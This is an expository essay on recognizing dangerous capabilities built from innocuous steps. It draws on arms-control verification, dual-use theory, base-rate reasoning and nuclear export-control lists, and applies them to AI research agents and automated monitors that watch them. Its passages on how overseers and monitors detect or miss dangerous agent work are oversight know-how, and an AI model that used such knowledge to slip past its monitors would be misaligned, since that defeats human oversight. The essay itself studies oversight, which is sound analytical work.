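# Recognizing dangerous capability development from individually innocuous technical steps

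## How harmless steps can add up to a dangerous technology

A dangerous technology, such as a biological weapon or a practical way to break common encryption, usually results from many separate pieces of work. People buy equipment, run experiments, hire staff and do calculations. Most of these activities also have ordinary purposes, so someone who looks at only one of them will often find nothing wrong. Governments have faced this problem for as long as they have tried to limit nuclear, chemical and biological weapons while leaving related industries free to operate. The problem now also arises with AI systems, which do a growing share of technical research in long runs of small steps, possibly without anyone reading each one.

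### Basic terms

A fermenter is a tank for growing microorganisms under controlled conditions. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach about AI, points out that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Such an item is dual use, meaning that it has both a legitimate civilian use and a use in a weapon or other dangerous technology. Skills, data and research results can also be dual use. A particular tank's end use is the purpose it finally serves.

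An engineer can tell from a fermenter's specification that it is dual use, but not what its end use will be. The end use depends on what the owner does later and can change after a sale, a bankruptcy or a change of government.

Overseers have to judge end use from the outside. An overseer here means whoever is responsible for noticing dangerous work: an inspectorate, a licensing office, an intelligence service, an AI company or an automated monitor (software that reads what an AI system does and flags what looks wrong). Overseers have access to very different information. An inspector may be able to ask for the tank to be opened, while a licensing office has a purchase order and the buyer's name. An AI company has the text that passes through its model and may know nothing about the laboratory using it.

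Overseers have to rely on indicators, which are observable items, purchases or activities that make it more likely that a dangerous programme is under way. An order for a fermenter is a very weak indicator of a biological weapons programme, since brewers order fermenters all the time. It is a stronger indicator if the buyer has no brewery or vaccine business.

A research agent is an AI system that plans and carries out technical work over many steps, using tools, with little human direction. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, contrasts agents with chatbots, which answer one question or instruction at a time. Users give an agent a whole task, and it inspects files, runs commands and creates or changes documents and programs by itself.

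### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about dangerous research often slide between three questions:

- Is this step harmful?
- Is this project building a dangerous capability?
- Does anyone intend harm?

The harm in a step is what that one act does directly, and a laboratory safety officer can often judge it on the day. Capability is what the project as a whole enables its owners to do that they could not do at the start. Intent belongs to people and organizations, and the evidence for it comes from different sources, such as orders, budgets, letters and testimony. An overseer can be quite sure about one of these and have no idea about the others.

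A project can be dangerous even if an overseer has checked every step and found each one harmless. To conclude otherwise is to commit the fallacy of composition, which is the mistake of assuming that a property of every part must also be a property of the whole. For example, someone can file notches into a blank key until they match the pins of a particular lock and the key opens somebody's front door. No single notch is dangerous. The danger comes from the combination, so an overseer who examines the notches one at a time, however carefully, cannot find it.

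Quantity can have the same effect. Daley discusses a possible agreement between the United States and China under which each side would declare any AI training run that uses more than a set amount of computation. Training is the process that produces an AI model, and the largest runs use thousands of specialized chips. If developers split one run among several firms or countries, each share may look modest, and no one can see that the total passes the limit until someone adds the shares together. Daley therefore treats this as a problem of accounting and attribution, separate from finding a hidden cluster of chips.

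Even with better record-keeping, a training run that stays within the limit could still produce the kind of model the limit was meant to prevent, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computation. Some models also gain abilities from extra computation while answering a question, without a new training run. Daley concludes that the agreement would govern "a feasible warning indicator, not capability itself". The same is true of fermenters and nearly everything else an overseer can count.

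Whether a step causes harm does not show what the person taking it intends. A person who plans to do harm will probably begin with the same purchases as a person who plans to brew, and a step that hurts someone, such as a chemical spill, may be an accident in a project with no dangerous aim.

A dangerous capability can also arise without anyone intending harm. It can be a by-product, as when a company that masters large-scale fermentation for vaccines ends up with equipment and staff that a weapons programme would also need. It can result from division of labour, since each contributor may see only a small part of the work and have an honest reason for doing it. And people sometimes build a dangerous capability on purpose to defend against it, which is routine in computer security.

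An overseer should care about a dangerous capability even if nobody means to misuse it, because capabilities outlast the intentions of the people who built them. Owners change, staff leave, thieves copy files, and anyone can read a published result. But while the ability to do harm is a reason to look harder at a project's safeguards and end use, it does not prove wrongdoing. If it were enough to condemn a project, it would condemn much of the chemical and pharmaceutical industry, along with most research on computer security.

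### An example from cryptography

Cryptography offers a current example in which the three answers differ. RSA is a widely used method for protecting data and for proving that a message or software update comes from its claimed sender. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from their product takes an enormous amount of calculation, and RSA's security depends on this difference. Longer keys make the recovery harder. A 1024-bit key has more than 300 digits, and modern systems almost always use keys of at least 2048 bits, which have more than 600 digits.

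On 6 November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in the older 1024-bit version of RSA encryption. According to WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026), a Dutch news report, its researchers Dj Dvijotham and Abhradeep Thakurta led the work with two outside cryptographers, Nadia Heninger and Emmanuel Thomé. Attacking 1024-bit keys now takes less computing power than experts had thought. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2048 bits and above remain secure. The team attacked no real systems, and the company published two technical papers so that specialists could better measure the strength of encryption and reinforce modern standards in good time.

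For this project, the answers to the three questions are no, yes and no. The steps were mathematics and programming, and they harmed nobody. The result was still a capability, though a limited one, because a class of attacks took fewer resources than before. The stated purpose was defensive, and researchers choose retired systems such as 1024-bit RSA because they are safe to experiment on. An overseer who had asked only about the steps would have missed the new capability.

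This example does not show a dangerous capability building up unnoticed, because DeepMind's researchers knew they were looking for weaknesses and worked with two leading specialists. Much the same is true of Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The AI company announced in July that its researchers had used a model to find improved attacks on two other cryptographic algorithms, with no effect on any system in use.

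General mathematics is closer to the case where nobody is aiming at a capability. In October OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released more than 300 mathematical results that it credited to an internal model. The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* described concern among some of the world's leading cryptographers about where continued advances of this kind could lead. The concern is about future results rather than a danger in any of the released theorems. It is understandable because encryption depends on certain problems staying hard, and a mathematician or a model may make one of them easier to solve while working on something else.

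### How much of the work research agents now do

How much this matters for AI agents depends on how much research they carry out. The most detailed public figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report of 18 November that covers the tasks the company's researchers hand to agents. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 46% unaided in October, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives further figures from the same report. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely with the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded in 79% of cases when they monitored training runs for problems, and in 25% when they wrote the code that serves a finished model to users.

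OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over to agents, so the rise from 23% to 46% may reflect a different choice of tasks as well as better agents. The figures also cover only one company and one field, AI research, where nearly all the work happens on a computer. They are weak evidence about laboratories where people have to do experiments by hand.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion, though. The evaluation group METR tests publicly available models on skills that matter for AI research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these skills are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The measurement problem complicates oversight, because overseers would like to know what an agent can do before deciding how closely to watch it.

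Agents are taking over more and more of the steps at OpenAI, but people there still choose the project. In September OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report under the same main title, announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) likewise reported OpenAI's view that humans remain central to AI development.

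A technician who carries out a step may wonder what it is for and ask. When an agent does the work instead, that chance check is lost unless the agent or a monitor takes it over. There is also more work to oversee. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of the users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work, run three or more agents at the same time at some point each week. However, agents work through text and commands that a company can record, which gives an overseer fuller records than most human laboratories leave. A large part of the problem is that overseers may not be able to make sense of those records.

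### How an overseer can turn out

Most projects are harmless, and most of the time an overseer rightly leaves them alone. Otherwise, the overseer can recognize a real programme, miss it, or raise a false alarm by judging a harmless project to be dangerous. Iraq is a famous example of both errors. Inspectors missed its nuclear programme before 1991, and governments wrongly believed it had weapons programmes before the 2003 war.

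Recognizing a dangerous project is of little use if it happens too late. Daley remarks that a regime that detects a forbidden training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". An overseer therefore has to judge a project while it is still incomplete, when there are the fewest indicators.

False alarms hold up honest work and reduce the credibility that an overseer needs for the next warning. Cryptography had a scare of this sort in late November 2026. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, described two weeks of rumour, including false claims on social media that an AI model had broken RSA. Anthropic then published the four papers behind the rumours. One describes new methods that a future quantum computer could use to attack two newer encryption standards, but poses no immediate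 threat to either. The results in the other three support the security of that family of systems.

Such talk is not always empty. Less than a week later, on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematical problems on which encryption relies, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). These weaknesses were unrelated to the four papers. The companies found them while testing their models' capabilities, informed the US government, and said they posed no immediate threat to the public.

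An overseer can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, but measurement can't settle how much of each is tolerable. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides argued over on-site inspections, with the Soviets offering three a year and the Americans wanting seven. Daley notes that neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests. The balance between the two errors also depends on how easily anyone can tell civilian from military uses (distinguishability) and on how rare dangerous projects are among all those observed (the base rate).

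Some of the evidence on how well overseers do comes from theory, arms-control bodies' documents listing their indicators, and historical cases. For research agents, the evidence comes from experiments with AI monitors, companies' observations of their models in use, and proposals for new kinds of oversight.

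## Why dangerous and harmless work can look alike

Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, so the label "dual use" gives an overseer little idea of how hard a technology will be to monitor. Fermenters for vaccines and for weapons can look the same, while a battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), political scientists Vaynman and Volpe argue that two properties of a technology, distinguishability and integration, explain why states have managed to limit some weapons by agreement and not others.

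### Distinguishability and integration

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four attributes:

- Physical properties, such as size, shape and materials. Warships have large guns and heavy armour, which merchant ships lack. Some disease agents that also have peaceful uses are microscopic.
- The development pathway, meaning the equipment and methods that people use to make the thing. If both uses need the same production line, someone can work towards a weapon while appearing to work towards a civilian product.
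- Deployment, or where and how the owners keep and use it. In the 1970s American and Soviet space rockets stood above ground at large launch centres, while the two countries' missiles sat in underground silos at isolated sites.
- The speed of conversion from civilian to military use. A slow conversion gives other people more time to notice.

Integration is how widely a technology is used across military forces and the civilian economy. It has two attributes. Pervasiveness is the range of tasks the technology performs. Marginal cost is the cost of one more unit, and cheaper technologies spread more easily. Vaynman and Volpe score the military and civilian sides separately because they can differ greatly. Armies use artillery widely, but civilians use it for little except setting off avalanches safely.

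High integration makes inspections riskier because an inspector may learn more than the check requires. Someone who visits a civilian drone factory to check that it makes no armed drones may also learn trade secrets about its power systems. The visit may even reveal how many military drones the country could build in a war, which would help an enemy choose targets. When distinguishability is also low, the inspector needs to see more of the factory to make the check.

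### The four combinations

Agreement should be easiest when a technology's military and civilian versions are easy to tell apart and it has few uses. Long-range missiles met both conditions only around 1970. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on missiles in 1964, the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. The Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles had moved into hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still left from well-known sites. American intelligence could now tell them apart, so the US government stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT).

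Nuclear technology also has few uses, but its military and civilian forms are hard to distinguish. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it for a bomb. A 1963 American intelligence estimate described the early stages of the plutonium route as "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". Inspectors therefore have to go inside the plants. Vaynman and Volpe argue that states accept this because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of their armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal civilian nuclear know-how, but mentioned no security risk beyond that industry.

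Warships are the opposite case. Ships are widely used by both militaries and civilians, and a visit to a shipyard could reveal a great deal, but a battleship is easy to recognize from outside. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships without any inspections. When states need to inspect widely used weapons, they restrict the inspections. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, for instance, limited where and when inspectors could go.

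Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Inspectors need close access to these technologies, and states have the strongest reasons to refuse it. Spacecraft entered the dead zone in the 1970s. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to sabotage it, and by then satellites served ordinary military forces and many businesses. The superpowers held three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989, and all three failed. The Soviets repeatedly asked to count the American Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove that it was not. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might disclose too much about American military and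 civilian systems.

Dangerous and harmless versions of a technology can evidently become easier or harder to tell apart within a few years. Rockets became easier to tell apart while spacecraft became harder, so an overseer's list of indicators can go out of date. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, though Daley places the large computing clusters that train it somewhere between the extremes.

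### How well the theory fits the record

Vaynman and Volpe tested their theory on 24 technologies, from firearms to cyber weapons. They aimed to include everything that states have used in the modern era as a weapon or a vehicle for weapons. Five of the 24 changed category over time, which gives 29 episodes. They scored distinguishability and integration as high or low for each episode, then used treaties, negotiating records and intelligence documents to check whether states had run into the difficulties the theory predicts.

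| Distinguishability | Integration | Example | Episodes | Vaynman and Volpe's rating of support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Long-range missiles after 1970 | 2 | 2 strong |
| Low | Low | Nuclear technology | 6 | 4 strong, 2 neutral |
| High | High | Warships | 16 | 13 strong, 3 neutral |
| Low | High | Spacecraft after 1970 | 5 | 4 strong, 1 moderate |

No episode counts against the theory. In most of the neutral ones, something else explains the outcome, as when the victors of a war imposed torpedo limits on the losers. Biotechnology is the only technology in the dead zone with a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system.

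These results are less conclusive than they look. Vaynman and Volpe devised the theory, scored the technologies and judged how well each outcome fitted, all while knowing the outcomes. Under the codebook in their online appendix, the coder weighs the attributes by importance and then chooses high or low. The codebook has no fixed weights, and its steps do not include a second, independent scoring.

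Chemistry and biology show how much a classification can depend on judgement. In the dataset, chemical technology and biotechnology after 1953 have identical scores: low distinguishability, low military integration and high civilian integration. Vaynman and Volpe nevertheless group chemistry with nuclear technology and put biotechnology in the dead zone. Their grouping matches what happened, since the chemical weapons treaty has intrusive inspections and the biological one has none. There may be good reasons for treating the two differently, but no one could have predicted from the scores alone which treaty would get inspectors.

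The missile case also has a rival explanation. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the agreements of the 1970s became possible because missiles and space rockets had become more different from each other, and that better satellites contributed little. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) attributes the agreements to better satellites. Both changes happened within the same few years, so we can't tell from this case alone how much each contributed.

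Politics also matters, because the theory describes the effect of technology with everything else held equal, which is rarely the case in practice. According to the summary in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), Vaynman argues in her more recent book that uncertainty from domestic changes, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make agreements between adversaries possible.

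The dataset covers finished weapons and the vehicles that carry them, but it leaves out components and production equipment, which are mostly what an overseer sees as a project is built up step by step. This may be the dataset's most important limit for overseeing research. Vaynman and Volpe excluded such items because states seldom have much reason to limit them by treaty, so including them would have made the theory look better supported than it is. In a quick illustrative scoring, they rated vacuum pumps, semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and widely used.

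The Allied inspectors who supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War had trouble telling military production from civilian production. Germany had about 7,000 factories, many of which could make both arms and civilian goods, and it argued that it needed them to pay reparations. The inspectors had orders to separate general machinery from machinery meant for weapons, but many machines could serve either purpose, and one firm made artillery under cover of railway work. The inspectors left much of the equipment in place and relied on repeated surprise visits. Coe and Vaynman report that British and French officials thought the supervision worked, but Germany had lost the war and could not refuse it.

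### Why the innocent may refuse to be watched

States often refuse inspectors when they can. Coe and Vaynman find this puzzling at first, because weapons are expensive and two rivals would often be better off if both agreed to build fewer. Rivals who fear cheating could let each other's inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman attribute the refusals to a trade-off between transparency and security, because inspectors see more than what they came to check.

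They set this out in a mathematical model with two states. One state may secretly try to arm. The other watches, and can respond by attacking or by arming in turn. A deal gives the first state benefits that it loses if the second finds out it has cheated. Leaving aside a discount for benefits that come later, the first state will keep to the deal if:

(chance of losing the benefits) × (value of the benefits) ≥ (chance that arming succeeds) × (gain from being armed) − (cost of arming)

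A cheating state loses the benefits if it succeeds, because its new weapons become known, or if it fails and the watcher detects the attempt. Better monitoring makes detection more likely, which raises the left side of the formula. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if transparency is below a certain level.

There is also a maximum level of monitoring, beyond which the watching state learns so much about its rival's weaknesses that it would gain more by attacking or out-arming it than by keeping the deal. The two states can agree only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. The model implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, and monitoring would never need to be perfect.

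Coe and Vaynman support the model with government records. Between the world wars, the British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear if another country began building a battleship, so the naval treaties did not need inspectors. Limits on armies and air forces would have required them. Britain objected to inspections because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty did not want other countries to see the "bareness of the cupboard".

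In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and in any place. American officials later concluded that they could not accept the same inspections at home. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles succeeded with a narrower arrangement, in which a factory sensor showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the details of the others.

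Refusing an inspection is weaker evidence of guilt than it may seem, because the owner of a harmless project may have other secrets that an inspection could expose. Coe and Vaynman argue that this was true of Iraq before 2003, when its government feared that inspections would help its enemies overthrow it.

They suggest that a trusted third party could inspect a state and report only whether it had complied, but a rival may infiltrate the third party. They also expect better remote sensing to help, since it reduces the need for inspectors. Daley is less sure, because the analysis that helps sensors detect a violation also helps them uncover secrets.

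To keep their model simple, Coe and Vaynman assume that the watching state may miss cheating but never sees cheating where there is none. They note that deals become harder to sustain as false alarms become more common, because a state that complies may still face punishment. When an overseer screens thousands of ordinary projects, false alarms can easily become the main difficulty.

### What one weak sign proves

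Suppose an overseer checks many projects for a particular sign of danger, such as an unusual purchase. The probability that a project showing the sign is dangerous depends on three numbers: the share of all observed projects that are dangerous (the base rate), the share of dangerous projects that show the sign (its sensitivity), and the share of harmless projects that also show it.

Buying a fermenter could have a sensitivity of 100% for biological weapons programmes and still be a very weak indicator. The overseer also needs to know a sign's discriminatory value, which is how far it points to one particular activity rather than to many. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the share of dangerous projects that show the sign by the share of harmless projects that do. A ratio of 1 means that the sign is useless, and higher ratios mean stronger evidence. Nuclear inspectors make a similar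 judgement without numbers when they rate their indicators as strong, medium or weak.

In an invented example, one project in 10,000 is dangerous, and a warning sign appears in 80% of dangerous projects and 5% of harmless ones. The sign's likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 5, or 16.

Suppose an overseer screens a million projects for a warning sign. A hundred of the projects are dangerous, and 80 of these show the sign. The other 999,900 are harmless, but 5% of them, or 49,995, show it too. The overseer therefore flags 50,075 projects, of which about 0.16% are dangerous. That is 16 times the base rate, but there are still about 625 false alarms for each dangerous project flagged.

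Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer more quickly. The overseer multiplies the odds of danger before seeing the sign by the likelihood ratio. Here the ratio is 16, so the odds rise from one dangerous project for every 9,999 harmless ones to 16 for every 9,999.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that is right 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far too high in such cases because they overlook the base rate, which here is how rare the disease is. This mistake is known as the base-rate fallacy.

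Axelsson then applied the reasoning to software that searches computer records for break-ins. He imagined a small office whose machines produce a million records a day, about 20 of them from intruders. Software that caught all 20 could wrongly flag only about one harmless record in 100,000 if two thirds of its alarms were to be genuine. At 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% would be genuine, and Axelsson expected the person in charge to stop paying attention. The calculation is old and doesn't show how well today's monitors perform, but it applies to any monitor that searches a lot of ordinary activity for something rare.

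The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) describes a hypothetical screening of 10,000 security agency employees, 10 of whom are spies, using a lie detector more accurate than any real one is likely to be. If the examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, they will also accuse about 1,600 loyal employees. If they give the same test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of whom are guilty, the great majority of those who fail will be guilty. Over the range of values the Council examined, the base rate (the share of people tested who are guilty) affected the number of false alarms more than the test's accuracy did.

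An overseer can therefore gain a lot by starting with a group in which danger is less rare, such as projects someone has already reported. A weak sign can also help create such a group. In the invented example, an overseer who follows up only the flagged projects has about a twentieth as many to examine but misses 20 of the 100 dangerous ones. That may be worth doing if the follow-up is cheap and does not harm the people concerned, but the sign would be a very poor basis for shutting projects down.

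The same reasoning suggests why the dead zone is difficult even without a treaty or a reluctant state. If a technology's dangerous and harmless uses look alike, most signs will have likelihood ratios close to 1. If the technology is also in use everywhere, harmless projects will far outnumber dangerous ones, so the base rate will be low.

### What several weak signs prove together

Several weak signs can add up to strong evidence if they are independent, meaning that a harmless project that shows one sign is no more likely than other harmless projects to show the next, and that the same holds among dangerous projects. Each new sign then multiplies the odds that a project is dangerous by that sign's likelihood ratio. If the overseer in the invented example flags only projects that show all of several independent signs, each as informative as the first, the results per million projects are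 as follows.

| Signs required | Dangerous projects flagged | Harmless projects flagged | Chance that a flagged project is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 49,995 | 0.16% |
| 2 | 64 | 2,500 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 51 | 125 | 29% |
| 4 | 41 | 6 | 87% |

Three signs together multiply the odds that a project is dangerous by 16 × 16 × 16, or 4,096, and raise the probability from 0.01% to about 29%. That justifies a serious investigation, even though no single sign would justify much suspicion. It doesn't justify an accusation, because more than two thirds of the flagged projects are harmless. Requiring all three signs reduces false alarms, but the overseer then misses 49 of the 100 dangerous projects, up from 20 with a single sign.

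Signs that share a cause may not be separate pieces of evidence. Suppose a company hires microbiologists, rents a larger building and starts to use more electricity. All three signs may follow from one decision to expand vaccine production. If the second and third signs appear whenever the first does, in harmless and dangerous projects alike, they add no evidence and the probability stays at 0.16%. With a research agent, three alerts could likewise all come from one phrase in the user's instructions.

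Most real signs probably fall in between. Suppose a harmless project with the first sign has a 50% chance of showing each of the other two, instead of 5%, while the chance for dangerous projects remains 80%. Each extra sign then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.6, and all three together raise the probability to about 0.4%. An overseer who wrongly assumed independence would put it at 29%, about 70 times too high.

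### Numbers that theory cannot supply

An overseer needs a base rate to use this method on real projects, but usually cannot measure one. The National Research Council states that nobody ever knows the true base rate in a screening programme, because some of the people it is meant to find are never found. Axelsson likewise called the probabilities in his calculation subjective. Rough limits are sometimes possible. The council noted that the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history, and argued that the true rate of serious threats was very low even if there were ten times as many as the press had reported.

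A rough guess at how common dangerous projects are may not be good enough. The three independent signs in the example raise the probability that a project is dangerous to about 80% if one project in 1,000 is dangerous, but to only about 4% if one in 100,000 is. Two careful overseers with different estimates of that rate could therefore agree about every piece of evidence and still disagree about whether to act.

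Independence is just as hard to establish. An overseer can study many ordinary companies and laboratories to find out whether signs tend to occur together in harmless projects. But few dangerous projects are known, and those may differ from the ones that were never discovered. People hiding a project can also change their behaviour once they know what overseers look for, so a sign common in past programmes may be missing from the next one.

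## How export-control groups chose what to list

Governments that control exports have no reliable base rates or likelihood ratios either, but they must still decide which orders an official should look at. Since the 1970s, groups of supplier countries have made many of these decisions together and published them as lists. A company generally needs a licence from its government to sell a listed item abroad. An order for such an item is rarely strong evidence of a weapons programme, but it gives the licensing office a reason to ask who is buying it and what for.

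Evans (2014) argues in *Revising export control lists* that every export-control system depends on three assumptions: governments can define the items, they know whom to keep them from, and they can control the transfers. The lists define the items, which has been difficult even for equipment that only the nuclear industry uses.

### The trigger list

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, bars its members from supplying certain nuclear goods to a country without nuclear weapons unless the nuclear material involved is under safeguards, the inspections and accounting checks of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The rule covers nuclear material and any equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce the kinds of uranium and plutonium that can fuel a reactor or a bomb. The negotiators did not define that phrase, so two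 suppliers could read it differently and compete for the same order on unequal terms.

Between 1971 and 1974, fifteen supplier states met in Vienna to settle which exports required safeguards under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Swiss professor Claude Zangger chaired the group, which became known as the Zangger Committee. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the committee's own history. In 1974 the committee published a list of equipment and materials that its members thought required safeguards. People called it the trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for safeguards in the receiving country. The list now covers reactors and their special materials, along with plants that enrich uranium, make fuel, produce heavy water (which some reactors need) or recover plutonium from used fuel.

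Whether an item is "especially designed or prepared" depends on what its maker meant it to do. A pump designed for an enrichment plant qualifies, but an ordinary industrial pump does not. An order for a listed item is therefore strong evidence that the buyer is doing nuclear work. It is much weaker evidence that the buyer is building a bomb, because civilian nuclear power needs the same kinds of plant, so the committee required inspection as a condition of sale instead of banning such sales.

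The committee has revised the list more than a dozen times, usually to add detail as technology changed. Two recent changes narrowed it. In 2020 the committee clarified that nuclear-grade graphite is exempt when the buyer does not intend it for a reactor, and in November 2025 it limited the controls on heavy water to exports for reactor use. Both materials have other uses, so even a list of specifically nuclear goods includes a few items whose control depends on the end use.

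### The 1992 dual-use list

A second body, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), formed in 1975 after India exploded a nuclear device. It published its own version of the trigger list in 1978 and then did not meet for more than thirteen years. Strulak (1993), in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, attributes the gap to commercial interest, saying that some suppliers did not want to go beyond the conditions they had already accepted. Strulak was a Polish diplomat who chaired the group's 1992 meeting, so this is an insider's opinion.

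During those years neither group controlled dual-use items, which by definition fail any test that requires an item to be specially designed for nuclear work. The NSG began controlling them after it emerged that Iraq had bought unlisted dual-use items and used them to build trigger-list items, according to the group's paper in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2000).

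The members began work on a dual-use list in March 1991. A summary of a British government file, *Pages 36-39 from FCO 177-103*, describes one round of talks in Annapolis that October. The delegates broadly agreed on some items but suspected that others were not dual-use and belonged on the trigger list. They still needed to agree on what "dual-use" meant. Britain wanted to move the discussion of computers to a separate forum. In April 1992, the 27 members adopted a list of about 65 items in Warsaw.

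The NSG's trigger list is illustrative, since an unlisted item can still meet the test of special design. Its dual-use list is definitive, because dual-use items have no common feature that an official could test for. The group therefore describes each dual-use item narrowly and in technical detail, and includes only those it considers "significant" and "controllable".

A dual-use item's place on the list does not decide whether a sale may go ahead. Strulak gives three grounds on which suppliers agreed to refuse a transfer:

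- The buyer would use the item in work on a nuclear explosive or in a nuclear plant outside IAEA safeguards.
- There is an unacceptable risk that someone will divert it to such work.
- The transfer would be contrary to the aim of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

A licensing officer can therefore refuse an export because of an unacceptable risk, without proving a weapons end use. The guidelines do not define how much risk is unacceptable. The group later added the risk of nuclear terrorism as a ground for refusal.

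The guidelines also list factors for judging a buyer, and the 2019 version, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019), has nine. Several concern the buyer's country, such as whether it has joined the relevant treaties, accepts safeguards on all its nuclear activities and has working export controls. Others concern the buyer's record, including secret or illegal purchasing, earlier refusals and earlier diversions. An official should also ask whether the item suits the stated end use, and whether that end use suits the buyer. A dairy that orders equipment for handling corrosive gases would raise doubts even with a clean record.

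Telling dangerous orders from harmless ones depends heavily on these factors. The guidelines give no weights for them and no rule for combining them, although several can have the same cause. For example, a government that is hiding a weapons programme may stay outside the treaties, refuse safeguards and buy in secret.

Under the 1992 arrangement, members also notify each other when they refuse a dual-use export, and they agree not to approve the same transfer without first consulting the member that refused it. Without this rule, a buyer could take a refused order to another country, where officials would not know about the refusal.

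In an account of its work reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the NSG reports that suppliers have refused exports to few members of the non-proliferation treaty. Nearly all refusals have concerned countries with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. Refusals are a poor measure of how well the list works, since they leave out buyers who never applied because they expected a refusal, and licensed items that were later misused.

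Parts are a particular difficulty when harmless-looking steps can add up. Under the 2019 guidelines, nobody should be able to defeat the controls by shipping an item as components, but the members had not agreed on what counts as a component. Each government was to do what it could while the group continued to "seek a workable definition". The guidelines are clearer about a listed part inside an unlisted machine. The sale needs a licence if the part is the machine's principal element and the buyer could feasibly remove it or use it for something else. Officials decide whether a part is the principal element by considering quantity, value and the know-how involved.

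### Danger and practicality

Two other groups have published the criteria they use to choose items. The Australia Group coordinates export controls on materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons. It began in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons made largely with supplies from the international chemical industry. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and related dual-use goods. It succeeded a Western committee that restricted trade with communist countries during the Cold War.

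The Australia Group lists four "factors for consideration", which it describes as neither binding nor complete. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018) contains a basic test of military importance and four other criteria. Some of the criteria concern how dangerous an item is, and others whether a control would work.

| List | Criteria about danger | Criteria about whether a control would work |
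|---|---|---|
| Australia Group | Has anyone used or sought the item for chemical or biological weapons? Does it have significant potential for such use? | Would control hinder such weapons? Would it be practical to run and enforce? |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Is the item a major or key element in developing, making, using or improving military capabilities? | Do countries outside the group sell it? Can governments control its export effectively? Can they specify it clearly and objectively? Does another group already control it? |
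| NSG dual-use list | Is it "significant"? | Is it "controllable"? |

Practical criteria can keep a dangerous item off a list. If a country outside the Wassenaar Arrangement sells a machine freely, a licence requirement will send buyers there and cost members' companies sales. If nobody can describe the machine precisely enough for a customs officer to recognize it, exporters won't know whether they need a licence. These are sensible reasons for leaving an item out, but they don't make it harmless, so an overseer would be wrong to treat everything unlisted as safe.

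An item that governments cannot usefully control may still be worth watching. If a buyer can get a machine from ten countries, refusing a licence may achieve little, but knowing about the order could still help an overseer work out what the buyer is building. The IAEA has a separate reference document for recognizing nuclear programmes, the Physical Model.

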